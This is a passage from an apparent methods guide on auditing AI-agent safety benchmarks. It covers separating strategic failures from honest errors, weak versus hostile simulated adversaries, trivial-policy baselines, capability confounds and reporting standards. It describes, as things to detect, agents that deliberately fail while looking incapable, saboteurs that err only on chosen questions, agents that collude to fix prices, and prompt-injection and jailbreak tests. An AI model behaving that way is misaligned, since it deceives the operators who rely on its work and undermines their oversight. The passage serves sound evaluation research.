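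Two human experts and Opus 4.6 scored the same 52 posts. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 between the two humans and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and their consensus. A consensus of two people is less noisy than either person's scores, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is the better judge. The researchers also used these posts to choose Opus 4.6 from nine models, which may have inflated its score. The sample included posts with no evidence of scheming, on which agreement is probably easy, so the overall figure may overstate agreement near the threshold of 5. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because people and models can both be wrong about an agent's motives in the same way.

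### When to leave a failure undetermined

The default to ordinary error makes sense if strategic failures are rare. Suppose that 1 failure in 100 is strategic, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of strategic failures and 5% of honest ones (the numbers are invented). When the sign appears, the probability that the failure is strategic is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%.

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 72%. But signs are often not independent. A single misunderstanding can both make an error repeat and put a mistaken plan into the reasoning trace.

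Classing doubtful failures as errors by default keeps them from inflating a count of incidents, but it also hides how many there were. It would be a poor rule for an operator deciding whether an agent should keep its access to a payment system, where missing a saboteur could be costly. A separate label for undetermined cases avoids both problems.

"Inability" is a reasonable label if the agent also fails when working alone, if reminders and different incentives make no difference, and if honest copies of the model fail in the same way. "Strategy" requires evidence that the agent can do the task and behaviour that a misunderstanding would not explain, such as concealing what it did or performing differently when the consequences change. These checks cannot completely rule out strategy, because a capable agent can deliberately fail in ways that look like inability.

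"Undetermined" is the right label when the agent can do the task but either a misunderstanding or a hostile objective would explain its behavior. The label also fits when the log contains only one failure and nobody can rerun the agent from the same point, as may happen if the agent belongs to another company. The operator can still respond to the harm before anyone knows why the agent failed, for example by suspending its access to the payment system.

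## How can an existing benchmark be checked for the confound?

A reader can check a published benchmark for the confound by finding out what instructions the simulated adversary received, and then testing whether ordinary mistakes or general capability would explain the scores. The checks below start with the easiest, which is reading the paper. Some others need only the logged answers, but the last two usually require new runs.

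### Read how the adversary was built

A reader should check whether the researchers instructed or trained the adversary to be hostile, and whether they chose questions that its model tends to get wrong. These details may be in an appendix, as they are in the paper by Zheng and colleagues. If the adversary has no hostile objective, the benchmark can't measure resistance to sabotage, whatever the later checks find.

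An adversary that is hostile may still pose a different threat from the one the reader is worried about. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorted 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 by where the danger comes from:

| Source of the danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Malicious content in the agent's environment, such as a web page | 13 |
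| Interaction between agents | 9 |
| Pressure from the task or its incentives | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A harmful request from the user | 4 |

Even the nine multi-agent benchmarks differ in the threats they test. One gives some agents "dark" personality traits, another has agents secretly fix prices, and a third has no attacker and measures how much private information agents leak while they cooperate. Passing one of these three is weak evidence of how a system would do on the other two.

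Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks' safety rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly, was 0.10. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the safest on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data that agents read.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. On one of the four benchmarks, ten of the twelve models scored zero, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. Li and colleagues report that three leading models fell for essentially every attack on AgentDojo, a figure they calculated as one minus a "security" score. That calculation is right only if a high security score means the attack failed, which is worth confirming. If it means the opposite, the AgentDojo ranking is reversed, and a rough recalculation from the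 published scores puts W above 0.5. They defend the result by showing that it is consistent across most of AgentDojo's settings, but a reversed ranking would be just as consistent.

### Measure the adversary's accuracy alone

Some papers report only the average accuracy of all the agents' first answers. Suppose that k of n agents are adversaries and that this average is a. Even if the honest agents made no mistakes, the adversaries' own accuracy must be at least

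(na − (n − k)) / k.

This formula gives the earlier figure of about 57% for Zheng and colleagues' malicious agents, but it is much less useful when there are few adversaries. With one adversary among seven agents and an average of 80%, the lower limit is below zero, so the reader has to run the adversary's model.

The best check is to run the benchmark twice on the same questions, once with its adversary prompt and once with an ordinary honest prompt. The numbers in this table are invented.

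| Accuracy with the adversary prompt | Accuracy with an honest prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | A weak honest agent |
| 3% | 90% | A capable agent that gives wrong answers on purpose |
| 3% | 4% | A broken model, or questions chosen because the model fails them |
| 88% | 90% | An honest agent, or a saboteur that errs only on chosen questions |

Testing the model on a random sample of other questions can show whether the third case applies, because a broken model will fail those too. Checking for the fourth requires looking at the adversary's answers inside the group, since a selective saboteur may answer correctly when it works alone.

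The same runs allow an error analysis, which Bean and colleagues recommend to check whether a benchmark's failures are related more to a confounder than to what it is meant to measure. The reader can sort the questions by whether the adversary's model solves them when it is trying to. A weak honest agent will do most of its damage on questions it can't solve. If the group also fails often on questions the adversary can solve, the adversary's lack of ability is a less likely explanation.

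### Compare the defence with a plain vote

A defence should do better than a simple vote on the agents' first answers. By the earlier estimate, most of the groups in Zheng and colleagues' pilot did not. A reader who has the logs can count the actual votes and need not assume that the agents err independently.

The defence and the vote should be compared question by question. Suppose that, on 100 questions, the defence is right on nine that the vote gets wrong, and wrong on four that the vote gets right. The defence scores five points higher, but a gain of this size could easily be luck, because 13 coin tosses would split nine to four or more unevenly about 27% of the time.

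Many papers don't help readers with this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

Another check is to run the defence and the vote with no adversary present. If the defence gains as much without one, it is probably improving the group's answers in general, as Anand and Pappas's filter seems to have done.

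### Try a trivial policy

A trivial policy follows a fixed rule without looking at the evidence. If it scores well, the metric rewards something other than robustness.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example in R-Judge, which asks a model whether recorded agent runs are unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged runs that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe runs that the model flags:

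F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of all runs that are unsafe. F1 is then 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of 571 runs are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57.

Wang and colleagues say that all five models can tell safe runs from unsafe ones, but Claude 3 Haiku barely can. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe runs and on unsafe runs, was 0.51, and giving the same answer for every run would score 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the better metric here because a model can't score above 0.50 by always giving the more common answer.

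The formula also applies to a defence scored by its F1 at identifying malicious agents. Accusing everyone scores 0.92 if six of seven agents are malicious, but 0.25 if only one is.

Other trivial policies suit other metrics:

- Keep the first answer and ignore all messages. This gives a perfect score on any benchmark that counts only changes from right to wrong.
- Refuse every task. This passes a test that measures only safety, as 24 of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue do.
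- Always follow the agent with the strongest model. This would apparently score 100% in Zheng and colleagues' test with a probe.

### Swap in a same-model adversary

A reader can check for the confound by rerunning the benchmark with the same questions, network and defence, but replacing the adversary with a copy of the honest agents' model that has a hostile instruction. The new adversary also has to pass the manipulation checks.

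The main thing to look for is a change in the defences' ranking. For example, defence A might score 85% and defence B 80% when the adversary is a weak honest agent, but A might score 50% and B 75% against the same-model adversary. An operator worried about sabotage who relied on the published ranking would then choose the wrong defence. If both scores had fallen by about the same amount, the ranking would still be useful, though the published scores would be too high.

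If the defence is only a rule for combining answers, the reader can first test it without running a model, by replacing the adversary's entry in the log with a plausible wrong answer and a claim of full confidence, then applying the rule again. This test would have exposed the weakness in CP-WBFT that Lee and colleagues later demonstrated with real agents. If the agents revise their answers after reading one another's, the reader has to rerun the revisions but can reuse the honest agents' first answers.

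If a benchmark uses a weak honest agent as its adversary, the reader can run an even more direct test by putting honest models of different ability in that position and changing nothing else. Suppose models with solo accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% lead to group error rates of 24%, 17% and 11%. The group makes fewer errors as the model standing in for the adversary gets better at the task, which is what one would expect if the benchmark measures that model's mistakes.

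### Test whether the score only tracks general capability

The capability of the system under test can also distort a score. A group of strong models may look robust just because it makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a check for this in tests of single models. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

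They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks. The score is the first principal component of the results, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, here about 71%. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. For a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. Two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on MMLU correlated with that accuracy at 0.20 and 0.96.

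Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low and recommend that every new safety benchmark report the figure. They add that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

#### Partial correlation

A related question is whether two robustness benchmarks agree only because both track capability. Partial correlation estimates how far they would still agree among systems of equal capability. If x and y are the two robustness scores, z is capability and r is the correlation between a pair of them, then

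r(x, y given z) = (r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)) / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)].

Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.60, which looks like good convergent evidence, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 between them. The partial correlation is

(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.22.

Most of the agreement has gone, and the rest is uncertain. With 20 systems, the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.61.

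The adjustment removes too little if the capability score is noisy. In this example, if a fifth of the variation in that score were noise, a perfect measure of capability would bring the partial correlation down to about zero. The adjustment removes too much if capability is part of what makes a system robust. A group may resist sabotage because it is better at checking evidence, and the adjustment would subtract this advantage. A low partial correlation therefore shows that a benchmark adds little to a capability test, but the robustness may still be real.

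#### Four agent-safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests resistance to malicious instructions in tool output. They also ran AgentDojo, but on only five models. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In their study of seven models, those with higher AgentHarm scores tended to have lower scores on one R-Judge measure (a correlation of −0.64), which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A benchmark comparison of seven systems can therefore show a strong correlation where no relationship exists.

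Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on a separate test of customer-service tasks. After adjustment for capability, none of the three safety scores had a detectable relationship with success on those tasks. This is weak evidence of no relationship, because a test with 18 models would reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62.

One correlation did hold up after the adjustment for capability. AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safety training. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Capability could explain little of this agreement to begin with, because it correlated at only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance. The natural explanation is that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

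AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. Wang and colleagues checked whether this explained the correlation between the two tests by replacing the AgentHarm score with each model's refusal rate. The correlation fell only to 0.67, so incompetence probably doesn't explain it.

Their adjustment concerns the capability of the model under test. It can't show whether a simulated adversary was too weak, since a benchmark could pass this check even with an honest agent in the adversary's position. An audit of a multi-agent benchmark also needs the swaps described above.

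#### Testing a different label

An auditor can also check whether a benchmark's scores track another concept more closely than the one it is meant to test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a relabelling test for this, using results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The test takes a benchmark's average correlation, ignoring signs, with tests of a rival concept and subtracts its average correlation with other tests of its own concept. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ's accuracy score apparently correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

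A benchmark of resistance to sabotage may instead measure something else, most obviously tolerance for honest mistakes. If its rankings correlate on average at 0.70 with tests of that tolerance and at 0.45 with other sabotage tests, the difference of 0.25 favours the view that it measures tolerance. The auditor should choose tests with similar scoring for both comparisons, because Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Their released data could supply capability scores with little effort, but it covers only single-turn tasks, so the auditor would have to run the multi-agent tests.

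### What a benchmark paper should report

Authors can save readers most of this work. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, use representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (test questions that appear in a model's training data), use statistical methods, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Li and colleagues' minimum standard adds a stated threat model, the variation between repeated runs and the correlation with capability. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for reporting capability and robustness separately and fixing the number of attack attempts in advance.

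A paper that claims only tolerance for mistakes can leave out the hostile conditions, as long as it calls its weak agents unreliable rather than malicious. For a claim about malicious agents, the paper should report:

- **Threat:** whom the adversary stands for, what it wants, and what it can see and do.
- **Construction:** the adversary's model, its full prompt and any special training.
- **Behaviour:** its accuracy alone with hostile and honest prompts, and how often it refused or abandoned its role.
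- **Questions:** how the authors chose them, with results on a random sample if they selected for a gap between models.
- **Baselines:** the same system with no adversary and with an honest agent in the adversary's position, plus a plain vote and a trivial policy.
- **Strength of the attack:** results with a same-model adversary, and how many attempts it had to improve its attack.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for each main score, with the number of questions and of repeated runs.
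- **Capability:** the correlation between robustness and general capability, with the number of systems behind it.
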